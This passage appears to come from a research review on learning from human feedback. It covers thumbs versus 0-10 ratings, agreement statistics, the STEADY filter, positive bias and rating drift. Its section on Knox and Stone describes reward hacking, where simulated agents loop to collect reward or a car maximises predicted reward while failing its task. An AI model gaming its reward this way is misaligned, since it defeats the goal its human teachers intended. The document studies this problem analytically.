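The similarity between 76.3 and 77.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because allowing a two-point difference makes chance agreement more likely. If a person clicks at random, using every option equally often, the answers match half the time with two buttons. With eleven levels, there are 121 possible pairs of ratings, of which 11 (9.1 per cent) match exactly, 31 (25.6 per cent) are within one point and 49 (40.5 per cent) are within two.

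The usual correction rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table applies it under two assumptions. In the first pair of columns, people use all the options equally often. In the second pair, a generous rater gives thumbs up 70 per cent of the time, or spreads ratings evenly from 5 to 10.

| Answers that count as a match | Observed | Chance, even use | Corrected | Chance, generous use | Corrected |
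|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same thumb | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 | 58% | 0.44 |
| Same number | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 | 44.4% | 0.25 |
| Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 | 66.7% | 0.33 |

At a tolerance of two points, the scale does better than thumbs if raters use it evenly, but worse if they rate generously. Yu and colleagues claim that the difference vanishes, but they did not correct for chance. Their claim relies on two raw percentages that happen to coincide despite having different chance baselines.

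Real answers are not uniform. Most of Yu and colleagues' participants gave a balanced mix of high and low feedback, but some strongly preferred high values. The lean is much stronger in other settings. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people work alongside a robot in virtual reality and asked some of them for a thumbs up or down after every third delivery. They gave thumbs up 93 per cent of the time on average. Someone who clicked at random, with a 93 per cent chance of thumbs up each time, would agree with themselves 87 per cent of the time, more often than Yu and colleagues' participants did while watching the clips.

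Cohen's kappa is the same correction, with chance agreement calculated from how often raters actually give each answer. Kappa can be far lower than raw agreement. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models sorted about 62,000 texts into two categories and agreed on 97 per cent of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because one category made up about 5 per cent of the texts.

Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement has a similar effect. In *TADDLE* (2026), two people scored 90 peer reviews on a five-point scale and came within one point of each other on 96.7 per cent. Kappa, calculated with partial credit for near misses, was 0.56. Collapsing the scores into low and high reduced raw agreement to 84.4 per cent but gave a kappa of 0.64. With a different rule for partial credit, kappa for the five-point scores was 0.73. So the choice of statistic can decide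 which format looks more reliable, even when the same people score the same items.

A tolerance of two points also hides changes that matter to a learning algorithm. A 4 followed by a 6 counts as agreement, but subtracting 5 from each turns the 4 into a punishment and the 6 into a reward. A better comparison, which Yu and colleagues did not report, would split each person's numbers into approval and disapproval and check how often the two halves of the session agree. Another option, which they also did not report, is to correlate the two sets of ratings, as Preston and Colman did for shops and restaurants.

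### Changes between the two sessions

Random errors should mostly cancel over 100 clips, so a change in a person's average suggests a change in standards. Yu and colleagues counted a person as having shifted if their average moved by more than 0.05 with thumbs (5 clips in 100) or 0.5 points on the scale. Of the 90 people, 74 shifted, 33 of the 45 with thumbs and 41 of the 45 with numbers. Of those who shifted, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

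People are much more likely to cross the thumbs cutoff by chance than the scale cutoff, even though each is 5 per cent of the range. With C at 0.86 and no change in standards, the difference between two averages of 100 thumbs has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so around 30 per cent of people, or 14 of the 45, would cross the cutoff by chance. On the scale, with noise of 1.3 points per rating, fewer than one in 100 would. The shifts on the scale are therefore almost certainly real, but a good part of the 33 for thumbs may not be.

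Yu and colleagues also ran a significance test on each person's two sets of answers. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant change in the thumbs feedback of 15 of the 45 people and in the numeric feedback of 27 of the 45. They took this to support their hypothesis that binary feedback changes less, and said that scalar feedback is more sensitive to changes.

A difference in sensitivity between thumbs and ratings could explain much of the gap. For a difference to be significant before the correction for multiple tests, someone who approves of about half the clips has to change about 14 thumbs in the same direction, while someone who uses the whole scale evenly has to shift their ratings by only about 0.9 points on average. If the moves are spread evenly in quality, a change in standards of that size would flip about nine thumbs, too few to detect. So two groups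 whose standards shifted equally could produce very different counts.

This is partly a reason for designers to prefer the scale, since the shift happens whether or not anyone can measure it, and it is easier to correct when it shows up in the data. The experiment can't separate the possible causes, though, because practice, boredom and memory of earlier clips all changed between the first session and the second.

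### Differences between people

In the same test on pairs of people, the average person using thumbs differed significantly from 58.1 per cent of the others in their group, compared with 84.4 per cent for the average person using the 0-10 scale. Yu and colleagues conclude that learning from several people at once is likely to be difficult, and that an agent might be able to tell its teachers apart by their feedback patterns.

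The test compares each person's mix of answers and ignores which clip got which answer. One person who approves only of the odd-numbered clips and another who approves only of the even-numbered ones would look identical, though they never agree. Two people who rank the clips in the same order would look different if one rated every clip two points higher. So the 84.4 per cent mostly reflects differences in how people use the scale, and subtracting each person's average would remove some of those differences. It is weak evidence of how often people disagree about which moves are good.

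In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found disagreement that such a correction wouldn't fix. They had 36 people rate a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together. Everyone saw the same mistakes. Nearly all correct answers got a 10, but scores for mistakes averaged 4.2 with a standard deviation of 2.4.

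A mistaken choice could be close to right by including some of the correct cards or by satisfying some of the game's rules. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the rules, and twenty to both. When the researchers used these formulas to train simulated learners, the learners picked up the game significantly better from some reasonable ways of scoring than from others. A pair of buttons would probably have hidden most of these differences, since people could have marked every mistake "bad".

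### Did either format track the learning targets better?

Consistency is only useful if the answers are about the right thing. Yu and colleagues therefore correlated each person's feedback with three quantities from a trained version of the agent, one for each of the main algorithms. For COACH they used the advantage. For policy shaping they used the rank of each move among the five available, and for TAMER the move's share of the total action value in that state:

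normalised value = Q(s,a) / (sum of Q over all actions in s)

They compared the correlations for thumbs and numbers and found no significant difference on any of the three (p = 0.81, 0.75 and 0.97).

These results do not show that the formats are equally good. The high p-values mean that the observed differences were small, but with 45 people per group, the data are still compatible with a real difference of up to about half a standard deviation in either direction. Showing that the formats are similar would require an equivalence test, in which the researchers state in advance how large a difference they would ignore.

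The result is still a bit disappointing for the scale, because thumbs have only two values, which limits their correlation with the target. Even if a person approves of exactly the better half of the moves, the rank correlation with a target that has no ties is only about 0.87. Ratings can match the target's order more closely, but in this study they didn't measurably do so.

The 0-10 scale took little extra time. The whole study took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds with thumbs and 29 minutes 56 seconds with numbers, a difference of about 0.17 seconds per clip. Mechanical Turk's timings are crude, though, because they include any breaks.

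### How STEADY turns ratings into signed feedback

Yu and colleagues thought that the usual ways of feeding the numbers to an algorithm wasted useful information. They designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which sorts one person's ratings into a positive and a negative group as they arrive, then replaces each rating with a sign and a weight. It needs no labelled examples and no change to the learning algorithm.

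To start its two groups, STEADY averages the first 20 ratings and puts those above the average in the positive group and the rest in the negative group.

**Choosing a sign.** STEADY tries adding each new rating to one group, then the other, and keeps the choice that leaves the groups further apart. It measures the gap with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When every rating in one group is at least as high as every rating in the other, this is the difference between the two groups' averages.

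Suppose the positive group is 7, 8 and 9, the negative group is 1, 2 and 3, and the person now gives a 6. Adding it to the positive group makes the averages 7.5 and 2, a distance of 5.5. Adding it to the negative group makes them 8 and 3, a distance of 5. The first distance is larger, so the 6 is positive. For a more generous person whose groups are 8, 9, 10 and 4, 5, 6, the same rating gives distances of 3.25 and 3.75, so it is negative. The dividing line adapts to the person, and no one has to choose a midpoint.

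**Setting the weight.** STEADY then calculates what Yu and colleagues call a confidence degree. Let A be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and B the share that lies between its own group's average and the rating. If the rating is on the far side of its group's average, away from the other group, then

weight = 1 + A + B

If it is on the near side, towards the other group, then

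weight = 1 − A + B

For two well-separated groups, A is about 0.5. An unusually high rating in the positive group then gets a weight of nearly 2, a rating just above the group's average gets about 1.5, and one just below it gets about 0.5.

The second formula is odd because B grows as a rating gets closer to the other group. A borderline rating can get a weight near 1, twice that of a rating just below its group's average. This may be a misprint, since the weight is supposed to reflect how strongly the person feels. The author manuscript by Yu and colleagues has the same formula.

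Early ratings can land in the wrong group. To reduce the resulting overlap, STEADY swaps the lowest positive rating with the highest negative rating when a new rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages. It skips the swap if the new rating is one of those two.

The agent finally receives the sign multiplied by the weight, such as +1.8 or −0.6.

### What the robot learned

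To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained 225 TAMER agents from scratch on the button task, one for each of the 45 participants and each of five ways of processing the feedback. Every agent received its feedback in the same order and then ran ten times on the real arm. Yu and colleagues scored the runs with the programmed reward, under which the return could range from −50 to 14.

STEADY had a significantly higher average return than each of the other four. The last column of the table comes from subtracting those leads from one another.

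| Feedback used for training | Average return relative to STEADY | Relative to thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with STEADY | 0 | +4.22 |
| Thumbs | −4.22 | 0 |
| Ratings split at the midpoint | −4.99 | −0.77 |
| Ratings minus 5 | −5.12 | −0.90 |
| Ratings split by a sliding window | −6.07 | −1.85 |

Without STEADY, ratings did slightly worse than thumbs under every processing method Yu and colleagues tried. They report no statistical test of these smaller gaps, which could be noise. Still, the table gives little support to their remark that scalar feedback "is not inherently worse" even without stabilisation.

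Splitting ratings at the midpoint keeps only the sign, yet TAMER did about as well with it as with the full rating minus 5. So the sizes of the raw ratings gave TAMER almost no benefit here. STEADY could have helped by choosing better signs, by giving better weights, or both. Yu and colleagues didn't test the signs without the weights, so the experiment doesn't show which.

An adaptive dividing line isn't enough by itself, because the sliding window also has one and did worst. Its window is probably too short. The 100 clips cover six attempts, or about 17 clips per attempt, so a window of 20 covers roughly one attempt. During a bad attempt the window's average falls, and the least bad moves start to count as good. STEADY's groups keep older ratings, which should make its dividing line more stable.

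The headline comparison is also uneven, because Yu and colleagues passed the scalar data through a filter they had built for it but left the binary data unprocessed. They could have adjusted the thumbs too, for example by subtracting each person's approval rate. For someone who approves of 90 per cent of moves, a thumbs down is rare and informative, and this adjustment would turn it into −0.9 and each thumbs up into +0.1. Yu and colleagues also developed STEADY with the same 45 people's ratings that they used to evaluate it. Repeating the comparison with new raters would show how much of the 4.22-point difference remains.

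A different group of 45 people used each format, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. With groups this small, a few unusually careful or careless raters could affect the comparison. Having each person use both formats on different days would remove this problem, but using the first format might influence how they rate with the second.

The biggest limit on applying the result elsewhere is that the raters weren't really teaching, because the arm replayed a partly trained agent's recorded behaviour whatever they did. Raters couldn't keep punishing a bad habit until it stopped, and each agent had to learn from the recorded moves, which covered at most 100 of the task's 3,500 state-move combinations. The arm also didn't improve between sessions, so the experiment can't show whether people rate a skilled agent more strictly, which is the idea behind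 COACH.

Yu and colleagues chose an easy button task so that confusion about it wouldn't add noise. They expect STEADY to work on harder tasks and with other algorithms that accept binary feedback. That is reasonable because STEADY only changes the input, but they tested only one task and one algorithm. They acknowledge that the study was short and that they repeated each clip only once, because participants would have noticed more repeats.

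### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback and cite only this one for comparing noise in binary and scalar ratings. Yu's publication list, which runs to early 2026, includes several later studies of human feedback but no repeat of the experiment.

Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment suggests that prompting for an answer after every clip may have affected the results. They compared 21 people whom the system prompted for a thumb with 23 who could open the feedback menu whenever they liked. The prompted group gave about nine thumbs each, 93 per cent of them positive, while the second group gave about five each, 78 per cent of them positive. The second group's thumbs also matched much more closely how safe they later said they had felt. The prompts came just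 as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, so the effect of prompting is hard to separate from that of timing.

The Tufts group then studied how much a rating depends on the person giving it. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stopped 46 people in a university building and had them rate simulated robots on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They trained a model to predict each rating from the robot's reward, and it was right 33 per cent of the time. Adding the person's answers to a questionnaire about education, personality and experience with robots raised this to 56 per cent. When they dropped the neutral ratings and reduced the rest to positive or negative, adding the questionnaire answers raised accuracy from 79 to 87 per cent.

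The larger gain on the five-point scale fits the earlier finding that number ratings vary more between people than thumbs do. But Fang and colleagues divided individual ratings at random between training and testing, so the same people appeared in both. The model may have learned to recognise particular people from their questionnaires, and the gain could be much smaller for someone whose ratings were not in the training data.

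They also checked whether each rating matched the reward in being positive, neutral or negative. On average, only 52 per cent of a person's ratings did. The task was harder and had three categories, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.86 consistency for thumbs. But it shows that people can be fairly consistent and still disagree with the reward a designer has in mind.

Noisy ratings can still be good enough to learn from. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar returns. Agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings without the noise.

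The group's 2024 follow-up, *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), had people judge how much of a task was complete, from 0 to 100, and compared these judgments with ordinary quality ratings on the same range. The paper cites the 2023 experiment as evidence that human feedback is consistent only as an approximate value, and calls comparisons between scalar ratings unreliable. This reading is more cautious than the 2023 paper's own conclusion.

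In their in-person study, 40 passers-by steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream and then rated a replay of their own attempt. The average standard deviation between people was 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for quality. Some of that difference comes from the questions themselves, because an untouched task is clearly at 0 progress and a finished one at 100, while a quality score of 60 has no similar reference point. An online comparison found no significant difference in time or reported effort between the two questions.

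The online studies also produced a more troublesome result for TAMER, which relies on people to take an action's consequences into account. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start of making tea and carried on without it. At the last step, people rated the robot's progress at 23 out of 100 on average. The group rating quality gave that step 91, nearly the same as the 95 they gave when the whole task had gone perfectly. The quality group seems to have judged the movement itself, not whether it could still lead to a cup of tea.

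## How people use rewards when they teach

The raters who watched the button-pressing arm had no effect on what it did next. People behave differently when a learner responds to them. They use rewards to encourage it and try to steer it, and they change how they reward it as it improves. Most learning algorithms treat all of these rewards as scores for the last action.

### Training a simulated cook

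In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a computer game character, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick up and put down five objects, and use one object on another. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.75 chose Sophie's actions.

The teachers couldn't give orders, but they could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. These clicks were recorded only to show what people meant, and the algorithm didn't use them. Of the 18 teachers, 17 successfully taught the task.

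Many people used the object clicks to tell Sophie what to do next. The instructions described every message as feedback, so a reward attached to an object should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of these rewards did. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which makes little sense as praise. In interviews, many said they were trying to point out the next object.

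An algorithm that treats guidance as feedback credits the wrong action. If Sophie puts the eggs down in a useless place and the teacher then clicks approvingly on the spoon, Sophie becomes more likely to put the eggs there again.

The interface probably encouraged this habit, since clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. The study doesn't show how often people would try to guide an agent with only a slider or a pair of buttons. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes a later version of the game in which the left mouse button gave feedback and the right one gave guidance. With the separate guidance button, Sophie learned the task in fewer actions and failed less often.

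Rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the game. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward for every action. Some said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't react to it at once. This is a drawback because early rewards help the algorithm more than late ones.

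### Why approval outnumbers disapproval

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards that people gave Sophie were positive. This is an example of *positive bias*, people's tendency to give more approval than disapproval, even to a learner that performs badly.

Most people already gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Knox and Stone found the same imbalance in data from two earlier experiments with TAMER. In total, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

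Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may give up on punishment because it seems to do nothing. The algorithm lowers its estimate for the punished action, but the agent carries on with its next move, so it appears to ignore the teacher. Guidance may add to the bias too, since people presumably point mostly at objects they want the agent to use.

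To make punishment visible, Thomaz changed Sophie so that a reward below −0.25 made it reverse its last action where possible, for example by putting down something it had just picked up. In an online experiment with 97 people, Sophie failed significantly less often during training with this change than without it. The result shows that reversing is useful, but it is weak evidence of what people mean by a negative reward, because reversing would help Sophie avoid disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, whatever the teacher meant.

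### Teaching a dog to stay on the path

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a simpler task to find out what people expect a learner to do with rewards. A virtual dog on a three-by-three grid has to reach a house by following a path around a garden. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden.

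In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues showed 39 people 24 different dogs taking one step each, which covered every possible step on the grid. After each step, the participants set a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers coded the slider responses from −1 to 1.

Most people's feedback contained a *positive cycle*, a loop of behaviour that returns to its start with a net gain in reward. The main loop that Ho and colleagues tested takes three steps up the path and along the top, then three steps into, down through and out of the garden, back to the start. For 36 of the 39 people, the rewards around this loop outweighed the punishments, and the average gain was 1.20. A dog that maximised its reward could therefore keep walking the loop and never enter the house.

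People might not worry about this if they thought dogs hate scolding more than they like praise. But 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting neither.

The average response in this experiment was −0.03, but this may still reflect a positive bias, because only eight of the 24 steps followed the path towards the house or left the garden. Participants also had to answer on the slider after every step, whereas Sophie's teachers could stay silent instead of punishing.

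In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script that made it seem to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total reward was still positive for 24 people, with an average of +0.67. People had given smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, as if some were weaning it off them.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) extended the training in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. This time the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, and the average gain fell to 0.19, which isn't significantly different from zero. Correct steps along the path still earned 0.43 on average, so other loops could still have yielded a net gain. This result also only partly fits COACH's assumption that feedback is an advantage, because the advantage of a step the dog always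 takes would be zero.

### Reward as a prize or as a comment

A teacher could have one of two kinds of learner in mind. One kind wants rewards for their own sake and will do whatever collects the most of them. The other takes a reward as a comment that the last action was correct, and tries to work out which behaviour the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues model the second learner with Bayes' rule:

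P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

This learner treats praise for a step along the path as evidence that the step is part of the target behaviour, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop to collect the same praise.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that learners should treat feedback from other people as information about what to do, rather than as a reward to maximize. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. People often keep such habits after the mentor stops reading their work, because they learned something about good writing from the praise. If they had only wanted praise, the habit should have faded.

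People in the dog experiments don't divide neatly between these two views. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback and found two groups of 17 and a mixed group of five. One large group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other did what Ho and colleagues call *state training*, rewarding the dog for being on an acceptable tile even when it was walking along the path away from the house. Only five of these 17 had left the house out of their own description of the task, so most of them knew where the dog was supposed to go. Just one of the 39 gave feedback that suited a learner that tries to maximise reward.

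State training is also a problem for short-sighted learners. If steps forward and backward along the path both earn +1, a TAMER agent has no basis for choosing between them.

A stronger test is whether people change their feedback when a learner exploits it. Ho and colleagues ran three studies, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually responded to feedback. People gave feedback with five buttons over ten game days. Some trained algorithms that maximised reward, and others trained algorithms that treated feedback as a comment. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a comment reliably went on to the house.

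People did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path when the learner was a reward maximiser. In one study, they gave slightly higher rewards to maximisers that could plan ahead, even though these learners were the best at exploiting the rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a child who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. The task was possible, because simulated teachers that rewarded learners only for reaching the house could train every type of learner.

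Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. They have strong evidence against the view that people design incentives for a reward maximiser. The evidence that people have a particular message in mind is weaker, since a positive cycle (a loop of actions that earns a net reward) could also be a mistake. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by accident. A teacher might intend an incentive, fail to foresee the loop, and then fail to work out what went wrong in ten short days. Ho and colleagues also accept that people may use other strategies or a mix of them. Whether teachers are communicating or designing incentives badly, an agent that maximises the sum of their rewards will often behave in the wrong way.

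### How a loop can beat finishing

The damage depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose that each step towards the goal earns +1 and each step back costs 0.5. A learner is one step from the goal, where the task ends. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back, stepping forward again and repeating this forever earns

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 2.1, so the learner should never finish. With 0.75, it is 0.57, so finishing is better. The two options are equal when γ − 0.5 = 1 − γ², at a discount factor of about 0.82. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, which may have helped people succeed despite their positive bias.

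The table shows how the result changes with the reward for a step back. A step forward always earns 1, and so does finishing.

| Reward for a step back | Value of looping, γ = 0.75 | Value of looping, γ = 0.9 | Looping beats finishing when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.57 | −0.53 | never |
| −0.5 | 0.57 | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.62 |
| +1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is state training. Looping then beats finishing for any learner that cares about the future at all.

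A big enough reward at the end could also fix the problem, but it might have to be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.5 for each step back, looping is worth about 25, so the reward for the final step would have to be about 25 times the reward for an ordinary one. A slider that stops at 1 doesn't allow this unless the teacher keeps the other rewards tiny.

### Knox and Stone's tests with live trainers

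Knox and Stone tested whether such loops stop people from training an agent. Trainers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. One key gave a reward of +1 and another gave −1, and the trainers knew that faster pressing meant stronger feedback. The robot learned to predict these rewards, as TAMER does, and planned ahead to maximise the predicted total. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so its actions were nearly always the best ones for the rewards it predicted.

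Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to train robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The higher the discount factor, the fewer people got the robot to the water all five times. The drop from a discount factor of 0 was significant at 0.9 and at 1, but not at 0.7. Each group had only seven to ten people after exclusions.

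In each of Knox and Stone's groups, the robots that never found the water were those whose trainers gave the most reward relative to punishment. A single ratio of reward to punishment separated them from the robots that found it, and this threshold was lower in groups with higher discount factors.

After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive cycle. Half of the people who punished more than they rewarded still created one. The seven people who avoided cycles all gave less than 0.63 points of reward per point of punishment.

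The trainers' balance of reward and punishment also varied with the robot's discount factor. Every trainer gave more reward than punishment when the discount factor was 0, but most gave more punishment when it was 0.99 or 1. One person training a robot at 0.9 said that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. This supports the idea that people punish more when they can see punishment working. But robots with high discount factors also behaved worse, so their trainers had more to punish.

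In a second test, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and ran each model with 15 discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, yet in every case the car collected more predicted reward per attempt than at 0. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. The 19 people had originally trained a myopic agent, so they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

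#### Removing the end of the task

In the *episodic* version of Knox and Stone's maze experiment, reaching the water ended the robot's supply of reward, which in effect penalized success. One remedy is to use a discount factor of 0, as TAMER does. Another is to let the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with a *continuing* version, in which reaching the water sends the robot back to the start and later rewards still count.

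The loop example shows why this helps. Suppose every step forward earns +1 and the learner returns to the start after finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going forward is worth 10 and looping is worth 2.1. Under state training, looping is also worth 10, so the problem remains.

In the continuing version, success was about the same at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with 20 to 23 people per group. The discount factor was also no longer related to the balance of reward and punishment in these four groups.

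Looking ahead also helped robots adapt when the route changed. Knox and Stone tested the robots that had learned the route by blocking it near the end. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. The far-sighted robots had apparently learned something about where the water was, while the short-sighted ones had learned a sequence of moves.

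#### What still fails

The continuing version worked because the robot could constantly update all 30 cells, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone then tried a planner that mostly updates cells near the robot's current position, as many common algorithms do. With this local planner, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 with the full planner. They again suspect positive bias. Mostly positive rewards can keep the robot near familiar cells, just as they can stop a TAMER agent from trying new moves. With the local planner, the continuing version was no more successful than the episodic one.

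Knox and Stone then added a pit closer to the start than the water. The full planner with the continuing task still did best. In the episodic version, however, the local planner succeeded in reaching the water ten times significantly more often than the full planner. They attribute this to a worse planner being less likely to find the positive cycles. They recommend myopic learning for practical applications and leave far-sighted learning in complex tasks as a research problem.

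### Teachers who score the same mistakes differently

Myopic learners, which consider only immediate reward, avoid loops, but some people still teach them better than others. For the card game Set, Georgiou and colleagues trained one simulated learner on each person's way of scoring. Each learner predicted the score of every possible choice of three cards and picked the highest, so there was no future reward to exploit. On new boards, the learners found the right cards 62.9 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 3.2 to 100 per cent.

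All 36 people gave partial credit for mistakes, but some sensible, consistent ways of giving it were almost useless to the learner. The 12 people who knew machine learning well didn't train significantly better learners than the others, but with such a small group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The learners also never interacted with a real teacher, who might have changed approach after seeing a learner fail.

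### Do these habits come from the format?

None of these studies randomly assigned teachers to thumbs or a scale, so they can't show how much the format matters. Most used graded input. Sophie's teachers and the dog trainers had sliders, people teaching the live dog learners had five buttons, and people using Knox and Stone's two keys could express strength by pressing repeatedly. But people didn't always use the fine gradations. In the first dog experiment, Ho and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the slider settings were within 0.05 of one of the five marked points.

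Positive bias probably occurs with both thumbs and scales. It appeared with Sophie's slider and with Knox and Stone's two keys, and people who worked alongside a robot in virtual reality gave far more thumbs up than thumbs down. People could also use rewards as guidance in either format, since neither gives them a separate way to tell the agent what to do next.

Thumbs can prevent some positive cycles. A slider lets people punish mildly, and 85 per cent of the participants in Ho and colleagues' first experiment gave rewards at least as large as their punishments around the loop. With thumbs worth +1 and −1, stepping back and forth earns no net reward if the person gives every backward step a thumbs-down, as the first row of the table shows. It can still earn a net reward if the person stays silent about backward steps or approves of anything on the path. The dog's six-step loop can also remain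 a positive cycle. Someone who approves of the three path steps and the exit from the garden, and disapproves of the other two steps, gives the dog a net gain of 2 on every lap.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also make it harder to phase out rewards. Someone with a slider can give smaller rewards for a step the learner has mastered. With thumbs, the person has to keep giving full approval, stop responding, or disapprove of a correct step.

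In a task like Set, thumbs would hide the differences in partial credit, but they would also give the learner very little to learn from. The eight-card boards that Georgiou and colleagues used for their simulations have 56 possible choices of three cards, and only one is right. A strict teacher with two buttons would approve of about one random attempt in 56, and the other 55 would look equally bad to the learner.

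## How ratings of the same behaviour change over time

Many of the people who rated the robot arm's clips twice gave a different average rating the second time, and the dog trainers gave smaller rewards for steps the dog had already mastered. Both may be cases of *rating drift*, a change over time in how a person rates the same behaviour. A learning algorithm receives only the new rating, not the reason it changed, and there are at least six possible reasons.

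| Why the rating changed | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The behaviour changed | Mix in unchanged items and check whether their ratings moved too |
| The person's standard changed | Show the same person the same recording again |
| The person now compares with a better learner | Randomly assign people to watch good or bad performance first, then show everyone the same behaviour |
| The previous item coloured the judgement | Repeat the same items in a different order |
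| The person is tired | Show an item early to some people and late to others |
| Someone else is rating | Have two people rate the same items |

Most of these designs rule out only some of the possible explanations for a change in ratings. If someone rates an old recording lower than before, the behaviour can't have changed, but the rater could be tired or could have just watched a different clip.

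### Rating a learner against its own past

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people compare a learner with its own earlier performance. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

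Each person watched a dog take three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script regardless of the ratings. One group saw two bad walks first, another saw two alright walks and a third saw two good ones. The third walk was alright for every group, so all three groups rated the same first step of that walk.

| First two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median |
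|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step got significantly higher ratings after bad walks than after alright or good ones. The difference is large, though the groups were probably small, with roughly 15 to 20 people in each, judging by the reported averages and test statistics. Tiredness can't explain this result because every group rated three walks, although it could explain why trainers in other studies gave less feedback over time.

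The result supports COACH's assumption that feedback depends on what the learner usually does. For the robot arm in the earlier example, moving left is an improvement if the arm usually moves back, but worse than usual if it usually moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that trainers can deliberately reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punish it later.

However, the ratings don't fully match the advantage. The group that had watched two alright walks should have rated the step at about zero, but gave it −18.3. A dog that had got worse should have received the lowest ratings, but didn't. People may have praised improvement and otherwise judged the step against their instructions, which asked for the fastest route. The experiment also can't show whether people keep a running estimate of the learner's skill or just compare each walk with the one before.

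### Pref-GUIDE: comparing ratings only with their neighbours

A person who trains an agent in real time may watch it improve for ten minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) suggests that the person's expectations rise during this time. Early on, people reward an agent for exploring, but later they expect it to head for the goal, so they might praise a movement at first and criticise the same movement later. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar assumption about people who label actions "good" or "bad", but doesn't measure the change.

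Ji and Chen examined data from 50 people for signs that ratings of the same behaviour change over time. The data had been collected for an earlier system called GUIDE. Participants gave continuous ratings between −1 and 1 while watching agents learn the games Bowling (five minutes), Find Treasure (ten minutes) and Hide and Seek (ten minutes).

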